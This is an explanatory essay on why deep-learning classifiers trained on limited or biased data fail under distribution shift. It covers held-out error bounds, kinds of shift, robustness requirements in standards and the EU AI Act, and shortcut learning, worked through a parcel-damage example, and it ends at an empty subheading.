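# Robustness and generalisation in deep learning: how limited and biased training data makes classifiers fragile, and how to test for it

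## What a classifier learns from data, and what can change after training

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. In deep learning, the program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs fit a collection of labelled examples (inputs paired with the right answer), without anyone writing down a rule that separates the classes.

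A trained classifier's usefulness depends on its generalisation and robustness. Generalisation is how well it performs on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, which loosely means examples that arise in the same way and in the same proportions. Robustness is roughly how little its performance changes when conditions such as the light or the camera change. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, treat generalisation as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The standard test of a classifier measures only generalisation.

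Suppose a company wants to sort photographs of parcels into damaged and undamaged. It trains a classifier on 4,000 photographs, all taken in one warehouse with one camera. In 90% of them, a blue mat appears with damaged parcels and is absent with undamaged ones. In the other 400, the reverse is true. The classifier is right on 94.4% of held-out photographs from the same warehouse. The company now wants to use it in a second warehouse, with a different camera and lighting, and has to decide how much to rely on the 94.4% figure.

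### Training and held-out testing

Training needs a loss function, which gives a number for how far the classifier's output is from the right answer. Ideally the developer would minimise the average loss over everything the classifier could ever meet. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, writes this quantity, the expected risk, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\;\ell_\theta(x,y)$$

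where $x$ is the input, $y$ the label, $\theta$ the parameters, $\ell$ the loss, and $p$ the distribution, i.e. how probable each pairing of input and label is. Nobody knows $p$, so nobody can compute this. Training therefore minimises the average over the $n$ examples in hand, the empirical risk:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)$$

The average in that formula falls whenever the output moves closer to the label, whether the classifier used dents and torn cardboard or some other part of the photograph. A rule based only on the blue mat is right on 3,600 of the 4,000 training photographs. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it works only as long as the mat and the damage appear together.

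A low error on the training examples is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case of a program that memorises every training image and its label. It has perfect training accuracy but can only guess the label of a new image. *Generalization*, another chapter of the book, explains that the finished model depends on the particular training examples, so its error on them is a biased estimate of its error on new ones. The difference between the two errors is the generalisation gap. Theory can bound the gap in advance for some kinds of model, but for deep networks these bounds may require trillions of examples, when thousands are often enough in practice. Developers therefore mostly forgo guarantees and test the model on examples held back from training.

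A fixed classifier's error is easy to estimate from a held-out test set. The classifier gets each photograph either right or wrong, so the problem is like estimating the bias of a coin. If the true error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimate from $n$ test examples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)/n}$, which is never more than $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many examples. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that estimating the error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 10,000 test examples by the usual normal approximation, or about 15,000 by Hoeffding's inequality, which is more conservative but holds at any sample size.

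Papers often report the accuracy and leave the uncertainty out, a habit that Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, criticises. Gorriz prefers an upper bound on the true error $R$. For $n$ independent test examples with measured error $\hat{R}$, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose the parcel company held out 1,000 photographs and measured an error of 5.6%. The added term at 95% confidence is about 3.9 points, so the true error is below about 9.5%. This bound applies only to the first warehouse.

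### What a held-out score supports

The bound holds only if the test data are independent of the model, the samples are drawn independently from one distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption), and there are enough of them (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*).

It is easier to make a test set large enough than to keep it independent of the classifier's development. A developer who sees the test result, changes the model and tests again has let information from the test set into the design. Even without that leak, repeated testing produces misleading scores by chance. If each of 20 classifiers has an independent 5% chance of a misleading score, the probability of at least one is about 64%. When networks are trained on huge crawls of the web, the people evaluating them often do not know which examples were in the training data, so they cannot be sure the test set was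 independent to begin with.

The same-distribution assumption is worse, because it can't be tested directly and seems to fail more easily than one might expect. ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and in 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Established models did about 11–14% worse on the new photographs, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount. Recht's team attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of photographs came about. Overfitting from years of reusing the old test set is a less likely explanation, because it should not have shrunk over time, and the gap was narrower for the newer, more accurate models. So even people trying to reproduce a distribution ended up with a noticeably different one, and the parcel company makes no such attempt.

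The models did keep their ranking on the new photographs. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that this was generally true of image classifiers of the ImageNet period, whose order mostly carries over from one dataset to another although their accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. If the company is choosing between two classifiers with very different held-out scores, those scores are probably a fair guide to which will do better in the second warehouse.

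Classifiers with nearly equal test scores can perform differently on data unlike their training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) notes that held-out validation covers only future data from the training distribution. The team trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random numbers that initialised the final stage of training. Their scores were close together on 3,712 images from the standard test set. They were further apart on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller sample would not easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models also had nearly identical calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual outcomes, on all four familiar camera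 types but clearly different calibration on the unfamiliar one. The experiment covers one medical application and one unfamiliar camera type, so the size of the effect may not transfer, but the standard test gave no basis for choosing the model that would work best on the new camera type. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes more generally that, without further assumptions, validation on the training distribution is not a reliable way to choose a model for a different distribution.

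Even in principle, any guarantee about new data needs an assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a world in which photographs of cats and dogs look exactly as before but all the labels have swapped. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from the photographs alone, and every classifier trained in the old one would fail in the new one. In the theory, the assumption appears as an extra term in the error bound. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), in line with earlier work, sets out to bound the error in a new domain by the error in the original domain plus a measure of the shift between them. A held-out score estimates the error in the original domain but gives no information about the size of the shift.

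### Four kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use. Michel points out that this is too broad to be useful (it includes the swapped cats and dogs), so researchers usually classify shifts by what changes and what stays put. The probability of an input $x$ together with a label $y$ factors in two ways:

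$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

For parcels, the first product is how often a given photograph turns up, times the chance that a parcel photographed like that is damaged. The second is how common damage is, times how often damaged parcels produce that photograph. Three of the usual kinds of shift change one factor in a product and leave the other unchanged. In subpopulation shift, the data is modelled as a mixture of groups whose proportions change.

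| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, the inputs | $p(y\mid x)$ | A vision model trained on daytime images runs at night |
| Label shift | $p(y)$, how common each class is | $p(x\mid y)$ | A disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change |
| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$, the right label for a given input | $p(x)$ | The same soft drink goes by another name in another part of the United States |
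| Subpopulation shift | The share of each group in the data | The distribution within each group | Satellite images come from the same regions, but more of them from Africa |

The night-time example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), and the disease and soft drink examples come from *Dive into Deep Learning*. The satellite images come from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports that a land-use classifier had an accuracy of 55.3% on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. If those were the only two regions, overall accuracy would be 53% on a test set with 90% of its images from the Americas and 35% on one with 90% from Africa, with no change to the classifier or to any individual image.

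Concept shift is the hardest of the four to address. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that if the relation between inputs and labels can change arbitrarily, no method can be robust to it, because the learner has no access to what changes. (The paper also allows $p(x)$ to change under concept shift, so the table gives a stricter definition.) Covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because their mathematics is manageable. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that neither alone is enough for common tasks, and analyses a kind of shift that combines them. The move to the second warehouse is an example.

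### What changes for the parcels

The new camera and lights cause covariate shift, because they change the pixel values but not whether a corner is crushed. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe the underlying problem as measurement bias, in which a device distorts its readings in a systematic direction and a model trained on them may not generalise to data from another device. A standard correction for covariate shift gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. It is not much help here because it requires every kind of input in the new data to have had some chance of appearing in training, and the new camera's images had no such chance if they are distinct from the old camera's.

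The term "subpopulation shift" has a narrower and a wider usage. Koh and colleagues would call the new camera a problem of domain generalisation, because the training data contain no images from it. They reserve "subpopulation shift" for changes in the proportions of groups that were present in training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use the term more widely and count an attribute never seen in training as one of its four basic types. The narrower usage is better for the parcels because it separates groups with a small share of the training data, for which the developer has some photographs to test on, from a camera for which the developer has none.

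The blue mat is subpopulation shift in that narrower sense. Mat and damage divide the parcels into four groups, and at the first warehouse the two groups in which mat and damage agree make up 90% of the photographs. At the second warehouse the mat might lie under every parcel, or under none, or under some regardless of their condition. Each of those changes the proportions of the four groups. Yang and colleagues call this type a spurious correlation, and they show where it enters by splitting the input into core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which belong to the class, and attributes $a$ such as the mat:

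$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The middle factor is the mat's contribution. When a parcel is plainly torn open, the core features settle the matter, the factor is 1, and the mat adds nothing. When the dent is faint, a mat in the first warehouse pushes the factor for "damaged" above 1, and rightly so, since mats and damage really do go together there. If the second warehouse puts its mats down at random, the right value is 1 for every parcel, and a classifier that has absorbed the old value will call too many faint dents damage whenever it sees blue. So for the plain cases the mat's change is also a covariate shift, with $p(y\mid x)$ the same in both warehouses, and for the doubtful ones it isn't. (This is the arithmetic for an ideal predictor. A real network may lean on the mat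 even when the tear is obvious.)

The second warehouse could differ in two other ways. It may receive proportionally fewer damaged parcels. This would be label shift if damaged parcels looked the same on camera as before, but the new camera changes how they look, so the inputs and the class proportions would both change. The staff may also count scuffed tape as damage, although the first warehouse did not. The same photograph would then have a different correct label, which is concept shift, and the company could not detect it from unlabelled photographs alone, however many it collected. The example assumes that both warehouses define damage the same way, which a real company would have to check with the staff.

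## Stating what a classifier must be robust to

A classifier can keep its accuracy when the light dims but lose it when the camera changes. Calling it robust therefore means little unless we specify which changes we mean, over what range, and how much loss of accuracy we would accept. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness in these terms in *Beyond generalization*. A robustness target (the thing that should stay stable) is robust to a modifier (the thing that changes) if no change to the modifier within a stated domain moves the target by more than a stated tolerance.

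The parcel company might ask that accuracy fall by at most 3 percentage points when the light at the parcel is anywhere from 100 to 1,000 lux and the camera is either of the two warehouses' models. (Lux measures the light falling on a surface. A well-lit office desk gets about 500.) The target is accuracy, the modifier is the light and camera together, the domain is the range of lux with the two cameras, and the tolerance is 3 points. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ in the domain $D_M$ with tolerance $\alpha_T$ if and only if

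$$d_T\bigl(T,\;T\mid do(M=m)\bigr)\le\alpha_T\quad\text{for all } m\in D_M$$

where $d_T$ is a distance, i.e. a rule for how far apart two values of the target are.

The words "for all" make this definition strict, because a single bad condition in the domain breaks robustness, however rarely it occurs. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which weights conditions by how likely they are, so its result can be reassuring even when a rare condition is bad.

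The notation $do(M=m)$ comes from research on causality and means setting the modifier to $m$, rather than selecting cases where it happened to be $m$. Suppose the night shift works in dimmer light and also handles more of the badly crushed boxes, which are easier to classify. Comparing night photographs with day photographs would mix the effect of the light with the effect of the easier parcels. The definition refers to what would happen to accuracy if someone dimmed the lamps and changed nothing else. The claim can be true even if nobody does this, but a test that comes close to doing it is better evidence.

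An ordinary distance measure treats rises and falls in performance alike, so a classifier that gained 5 points under better lamps would violate a 3-point tolerance. Since the company only minds falls, it should count only those.

A robustness requirement can cover a classifier's individual answers as well as its accuracy. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 56 of 1,000 parcels at 500 lux and a different 56 at 100 lux. Its accuracy is the same, but 112 parcels have changed class. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the overview part of an international series on the robustness of neural networks, uses "stability" for how little the output changes when the input varies, and notes that a system can be robust or stable without being both. A company that photographs each parcel once may only need accuracy to stay the same as the lighting changes, but one that photographs parcels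 at both ends of a journey to find out who damaged them needs a classifier whose answers don't change with the lighting.

### Robustness and generalisation

Freiesleben and Grote, like Ben Braiek and Khomh, argue that robustness requires generalisation but is more than generalisation alone. The company's 94.4% figure, which covers only the first warehouse, shows the difference.

The definition also presupposes that the classifier's starting performance is good enough, which is less obvious because the formula doesn't contain it. Freiesleben and Grote argue that an analysis of robustness is only meaningful under this condition, because the definition measures change relative to the starting performance. For example, a program that calls every parcel undamaged has the same accuracy on the same parcels in any light, so it satisfies the formula with a tolerance of zero. A requirement should therefore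 set a minimum accuracy as well as a maximum fall in accuracy.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework for managing AI risk that the US standards agency is revising, treats robustness and generalisation as one property. It defines "robustness or generalizability" as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances", including uses that nobody anticipated at the start. Much of the disagreement with Freiesleben and Grote is about words. NIST uses "generalizable" for performance beyond the training conditions (out-of-distribution generalisation), while their argument concerns generalisation within one distribution. But a reader who sees "generalises well" in a developer's documentation can't tell which kind of generalisation the developer tested.

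Research papers use the term no more consistently. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Vagueness* that computer vision researchers have used "robustness" for accuracy on held-out test sets, for generalisation within and across domains, and for resistance to image corruptions or deliberate attacks. The first is simply generalisation. In work on text, "robustness" can mean that a prediction stays the same when some words are replaced.

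Freiesleben and Grote argue against replacing the term "robustness" with "out-of-distribution generalisation". They object that the latter leaves open which distribution the model should generalise to and how large a drop in performance is acceptable. That is a fair complaint about how people use the term, but anyone could add a distribution and a threshold to it, and for accuracy the result would be much the same as their own definition of robustness. Their better reason is that robustness also applies to targets other than performance, such as individual predictions or the explanations that accompany them. Robustness isn't always good for these other targets. For example, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, can stay much the same when the model changes, which makes them poor explanations of it.

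### General perturbations and application-specific shifts

Two examples from Tamponi and colleagues have the same kind of target but very different modifiers. Both studies measured how well a network that detects disease in medical images separated positive from negative cases before and after a change. In one study, the researchers tested a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides by altering the images with six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, they trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States.

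The attacks, like added noise and blur, are general perturbations, which are changes to the input that anyone can define without knowing where the network will be used. The move from Shenzhen to the United States is an application-specific shift, a change that can be expected in a particular use. The difference affects who sets the domain, how one can test it, and what the result means.

For a general perturbation, the test designer sets the range, for example by letting every pixel change by at most a fixed amount. For an application-specific shift, the range depends on where the classifier will be used, so someone has to find out what it is. The parcel company could measure the light levels in the second warehouse.

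A tester can compute most general perturbations from existing photographs. Adding a random number to every pixel, for example, usually requires no new labels either, because a little noise doesn't change whether a box is torn. Testing on a new camera or hospital generally requires new data, which may differ in more ways than the tester intended. In the tuberculosis example, the Shenzhen images showed confirmed tuberculosis, while the American ones showed features associated with tuberculosis, as well as other lung abnormalities. A fall in performance there could come from different patients or from a different meaning of "positive".

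Mathematical proof is also easier to attempt for general perturbations. ISO/IEC (2023), the second part of the series, covers formal methods, in which testers try to prove that a property holds across a whole domain instead of sampling from it. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) distinguishes local from global properties. A local property might be that a picture correctly classified as a car is still classified as a car after any rotation the test specifies, say 5 degrees. Proving this gives a guarantee for that picture only. A global property covers all valid inputs, and is difficult to state when individual input features, such as pixels, have no meaning on their own. For example, nobody can write down the set of pixel values that amounts to "a parcel in front of the new camera at 100 lux".

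Tests also differ in whether they look for the worst case or an average, and "worst case" has two meanings. Let $e_i(m)$ be 1 if the classifier is wrong about parcel $i$ under condition $m$, and 0 if it is right. Then

$$\max_{m\in D_M}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i(m)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{m\in D_M}e_i(m)$$

The left side is the error rate in the worst single condition. The right side is the error rate when the worst condition is chosen separately for each parcel. If there are three conditions and the classifier gets a different 5% of parcels wrong in each, the left side is 5% and the right side is 15%. Tests with deliberate attacks estimate the right side, because an attacker can tailor the change to the image. Tests with random noise usually average over the noise. The left side is the relevant measure for the warehouse requirement, since nobody adjusts the lamps for each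 parcel to fool the classifier. If senders could get compensation by putting a misleading sticker on an intact box, the right side would matter too. Freiesleben and Grote similarly note that resistance to attacks can be pivotal for self-driving cars but irrelevant for an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus.

A pass on a general test supports a claim like "noise of this strength lowers accuracy by at most 3 points on this test set". Such claims are useful for comparing classifiers, since every developer can run the same test. The definition alone can't establish whether the result predicts accuracy in a new warehouse, so that requires evidence. A pass on an application-specific test supports a claim about the conditions in its domain, which the company cares about, but it is of little use to a company with a different camera.

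Some changes can be either general or application-specific, depending on where their range came from. Multiplying every pixel value by 0.5 is a general perturbation, while photographing parcels at 100 lux because the loading bay gets that dark is an application-specific test. The two are not interchangeable, because a real camera in dim light may lengthen its exposure, blur a moving parcel and produce a grainier image, and the multiplication reproduces none of these effects. Noise can also be application-specific. A draft of the third part of the series (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists power-line interference in heart recordings among the perturbations that real systems meet. Rotation by 5 degrees is general if the tester picks the number for convenience, but application-specific if the camera's bracket can slip by that much.

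This division differs from two others in common use. Tamponi and colleagues describe the usual split between adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation, and natural robustness, which concerns changes that occur on their own. Random noise from a benchmark and a new camera both count as natural, although only the camera reflects conditions in the company's second warehouse. The ISO/IEC draft divides robustness into in-domain and out-of-distribution, according to whether the condition falls within the system's intended domain of use. Photographs from the second warehouse's camera would therefore test in-domain robustness if the developer's specification covers both warehouses, but out-of-distribution robustness if it covers only the first.

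### What official texts ask for

The ISO/IEC overview of 2021 defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No classifier literally meets this definition, because every model performs worse under some conditions, such as a world in which the labels for cats and dogs are swapped. The overview states that "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" is not a well-defined goal, since the same network could meet it fully or not at all depending on the inputs. Its example of a better goal requires inputs from the same domain, real or hypothetical, and a list of suitable metrics. It still doesn't specify how far the inputs may vary or how much performance may fall.

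The draft third part, dated December 2025, is much more exact. It would require developers to document the intended domain of use and the perturbations the system should withstand, and to set and justify a threshold for the drop in performance before the assessment. They would have to test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. A system would pass if its measured drop in performance was below the threshold. This is close to Freiesleben and Grote's definition, but the draft gives no values for any particular use. It also allows developers to achieve robustness through organisational measures, such as detecting a bad condition and handing over to a human operator.

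In European law, Article 15 of the AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. A parcel sorter would probably fall outside it, as the Act's high-risk areas are ones such as healthcare, education and law enforcement. In the wording reproduced by AESIA, high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article contains no metric, range or threshold. The European Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and the detail is left to standards. The article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas the ISO/IEC draft puts them under in-domain robustness, so a developer who tests "robustness" by one text may miss something the other includes. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness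 and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, set out to narrow this sort of gap between legal terms and machine-learning research.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act. Once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement ("presumption of conformity").

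There is no such standard for robustness yet. In December 2025, AESIA expected the foundational one to be prEN 18229-2, a European draft on accuracy and robustness. Comments on an early version closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025). By July, prEN 18229-2 was titled "Transparency" in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The old project appears to have split in two. The German standards body's entry for Part 5 of the series, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has the title "Robustness", a start date of 4 August 2026 and no draft. DIN gives the same start date for a separate Part 4 on accuracy. Searching by number can mislead, because DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency.

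Tamponi and colleagues think general standards of this kind will not be enough. A report from the Commission's research centre calls for a small number of requirements that apply to all sectors and are also prescriptive enough to use, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies goes further and includes a call for at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from according to their system's purpose. Tamponi and colleagues propose domain-specific standards beneath the general ones, a catalogue of relevant perturbations for each domain, and a repository of tests that providers can add to.

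The texts are vague, but some of the vagueness is unavoidable. No law that covers both exam grading and X-rays could specify a lighting level such as 100 lux. A general standard can require the provider to specify the target, modifier, domain and tolerance before testing, as the ISO/IEC draft would, but the provider could then choose an easy domain. An auditor could compare that choice with a catalogue of the perturbations expected in the field, if there were one.

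### The parcel requirement and its verdicts

With a reference condition and a minimum accuracy added, the company's requirement could read:

> The classifier's accuracy shall be at least 90% with camera A and 500 lux at the parcel. With either camera A or camera B, and any light level from 100 to 1,000 lux at the parcel, accuracy shall be no more than 3 percentage points below its value with camera A at 500 lux.

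Camera A is the first warehouse's model and camera B the second's. (A real document would give makes and settings.) Suppose the company tests one fixed classifier and gets these accuracies, which are invented for the example:

| | 50 lux | 100 lux | 200 lux | 500 lux | 1,000 lux |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera A | 89.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| Camera B | 84.5% | 90.9% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 92.8% |

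The reference value is 94.4%, so accuracy may go down to 91.4%. Camera B at 100 lux is below that, and the classifier fails. Other wordings give other verdicts on the same numbers:

| Domain | Tolerance | Largest fall | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100–1,000 lux, both cameras | 3 points | 3.5 points | Fail |
| 100–1,000 lux, both cameras | 4 points | 3.5 points | Pass |
| 200–1,000 lux, both cameras | 3 points | 2.3 points | Pass |
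| 100–1,000 lux, camera A only | 3 points | 1.8 points | Pass |
| 50–1,000 lux, camera A only | 3 points | 5.4 points | Fail |

Less visible choices matter as much. If the company compared each camera with its own accuracy at 500 lux, camera B's largest fall would be 2.3 points and the classifier would pass. It would also pass if the company used the average fall over the eight conditions from 100 to 1,000 lux, which is 1.45 points. And it would pass if the company varied one thing at a time, because dimming the light to 100 lux lowers accuracy by 1.8 points with camera A, and switching to camera B lowers it by 1.2 points at 500 lux. The fall exceeds the limit only when both change together, which is a good argument for the ISO/IEC draft's rule about combinations.

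None of these wordings is wrong in itself, but the company should choose one before it sees the results. Raising the domain's lower end to 200 lux is reasonable if the company then installs more lamps or sends parcels to a person whenever the light drops below that level. Without such a measure, the change only removes the failing condition from the written specification.

The tolerance should depend on the consequences of errors. If the second warehouse handles 10,000 parcels a day, a 3-point drop in accuracy means up to 300 more mistakes daily. If 1,000 of those parcels are damaged and all the extra mistakes are missed damage, the share of damaged parcels that the classifier catches falls by 30 points. Tamponi and colleagues note that a shop looking for shoplifters may accept false alerts to miss fewer thieves. A company with similar priorities should set a requirement for the share of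 damaged parcels caught, either in place of the accuracy requirement or alongside it.

A measured fall is also only an estimate. With 200 lux as the lower end, the largest measured fall is 2.3 points. If each of the two accuracies comes from 1,000 separate photographs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points and the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is about 4.1 points, so the true fall could be well above the 3-point limit. Bringing the bound down to 3 would take about 6,900 photographs per condition. Photographing the same parcels in both conditions greatly reduces the number needed, because differences between parcels then cancel out. If 3.3% of parcels go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, about 2,350 pairs are enough. The ISO/IEC draft describes such paired data but decides the pass on the measured fall alone, while the 2021 overview calls for an appropriate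 statistical test. The statistical test is the better rule for a result this close to the limit.

Even a large paired test would miss the mat-only shortcut, because the requirement doesn't cover the blue mat. If the test photographs keep the first warehouse's pattern, the shortcut is still right on 90% of them, with either camera and in any light that shows the colour. It passes because it meets the minimum and its accuracy never falls, even though it uses no information from the parcels themselves. The company needs to add the mat to the modifiers, with a domain that includes both damaged and undamaged parcels, each with and without the mat.

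## How limited and biased data teach a network the wrong features

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call reliance on cues such as the blue mat "shortcut learning", and argue that many apparently separate failures of neural networks are instances of it. In one example, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Since some hospitals had higher rates of pneumonia than others, the network could predict pneumonia reasonably well with little information about the lungs.

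### How a shortcut passes the held-out test

Geirhos and colleagues explain shortcuts with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. They sort the possible decision rules by how far each one gets:

1. Some rules fail on the training pictures. "Star if there is a white pixel" is one, because both shapes are white.
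2. Some fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures from the same distribution. This is overfitting.
3. Some also pass the held-out test but fail when conditions change. Location is such a rule, and so is counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller.
4. The intended rule, shape, still works when the stars and moons change place or size.

Accuracy on the held-out test can't show whether a network has learned location or shape, because both give the right answer on every picture in it. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on the task, it learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes appeared elsewhere. The outcome depends on the network as well as the data, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

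They also argue that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts. Most cows stand on grass, so most of the cows in a dataset ten times the size will still be on grass.

### Too few examples and a misleading correlation

A network can learn the wrong features because it has too few training examples or because those examples contain a misleading correlation. More data affects these two problems differently.

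Suppose the parcel company had only 20 photographs, and the network could learn any of 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as a scratch on the floor. Each feature matches each label with probability one half. By luck alone, about six of the 1,000 will match the labels in at least 16 of the 20 photographs. With 200 photographs, practically none will match at least 160 labels, so adding photographs of the same kind solves the problem of chance matches.

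More photographs don't solve the problem with the mat. The mat coincides with damage in 90% of the photographs because of how the warehouse works, and that rate would be the same in four million photographs as in 4,000.

A small calculation shows how the faults interact. Assume that damaged and undamaged parcels are equally common, and reduce each photograph to two yes-or-no features. One is the mat, which agrees with the label 90% of the time. The other is the network's reading of the cardboard, which agrees 85% of the time. That is the core feature, as well as the network can learn it from the examples it has. If the features are independent within each class, Bayes' rule gives

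$$\ln\frac{P(\text{damaged}\mid m,c)}{P(\text{undamaged}\mid m,c)} = m\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}+c\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx 2.20\,m+1.73\,c$$

where $m$ and $c$ are $+1$ when the mat and the cardboard point to damage, and $-1$ when they don't. The two disagree in 22% of photographs. The mat then outweighs the cardboard, and it is right in 61% of those cases. The most accurate rule available therefore always gives the mat's answer. It scores 90% in the first warehouse and 50% in one where the mat is down at random. Relying on the cardboard alone would have scored 85% in both, but it would have looked worse in training and on the held-out test.

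Suppose the company adds photographs of many more kinds of damage, and the accuracy of the cardboard reading rises to 95%. Its weight becomes $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.94$, so the best rule follows the cardboard reading and scores 95% in both places, even though the mat is as misleading as before.

| Mat agrees with label in training | Cardboard reading is right | Best rule follows | Accuracy in first warehouse | Accuracy where the mat is random |
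| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | Cardboard | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 85% | Cardboard | 85% | 85% |
| 90% | 95% | Cardboard | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 85% | Mat | 90% | 50% |

Compared with the top row, a poorly learned core feature alone lowers the score by 10 points, and the misleading mat alone does not lower it. Together they lower it by 45 points. Adding photographs that show no new kinds of damage leaves the classifier in the bottom row, however many are added.

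The third row makes the network look slightly better than it is. The mat keeps its weight of 2.20 there, so a missing mat would still outweigh a faint dent that makes damage 80% likely (a weight of $\ln 4\approx 1.39$).

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression models between dependence on a spurious feature and test loss. Like the bottom row, this implies that using the spurious feature can improve performance on the training distribution.

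### When the core feature would have been enough

The calculation explains why a network would use a cue when the core feature is less accurate than the cue. Networks also use cues when the core feature alone would be enough for correct classification, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain this.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce simple functions. People often cite it to explain why networks generalise well, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the harm it can do in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, with one class on each side. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands, so five bands need four pieces.

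Their artificial datasets had one simple feature and many complex ones, and each feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which removes its connection with the label. The networks did no better than chance when the simple feature was shuffled, but their accuracy didn't change when all the complex features were shuffled, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the simple feature was removed from the data.

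The same happened with images that showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues then changed the simple feature so that it could predict only 95% of labels, against 100% for each complex feature. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out data. This casts doubt on the third row of the table above, because a better core feature changes which rule is best, but training may not find that rule.

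It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because its features are easier to define. For example, nobody can count the cuts needed to recognise a dented parcel in a real photograph.

#### Geometric and statistical skews

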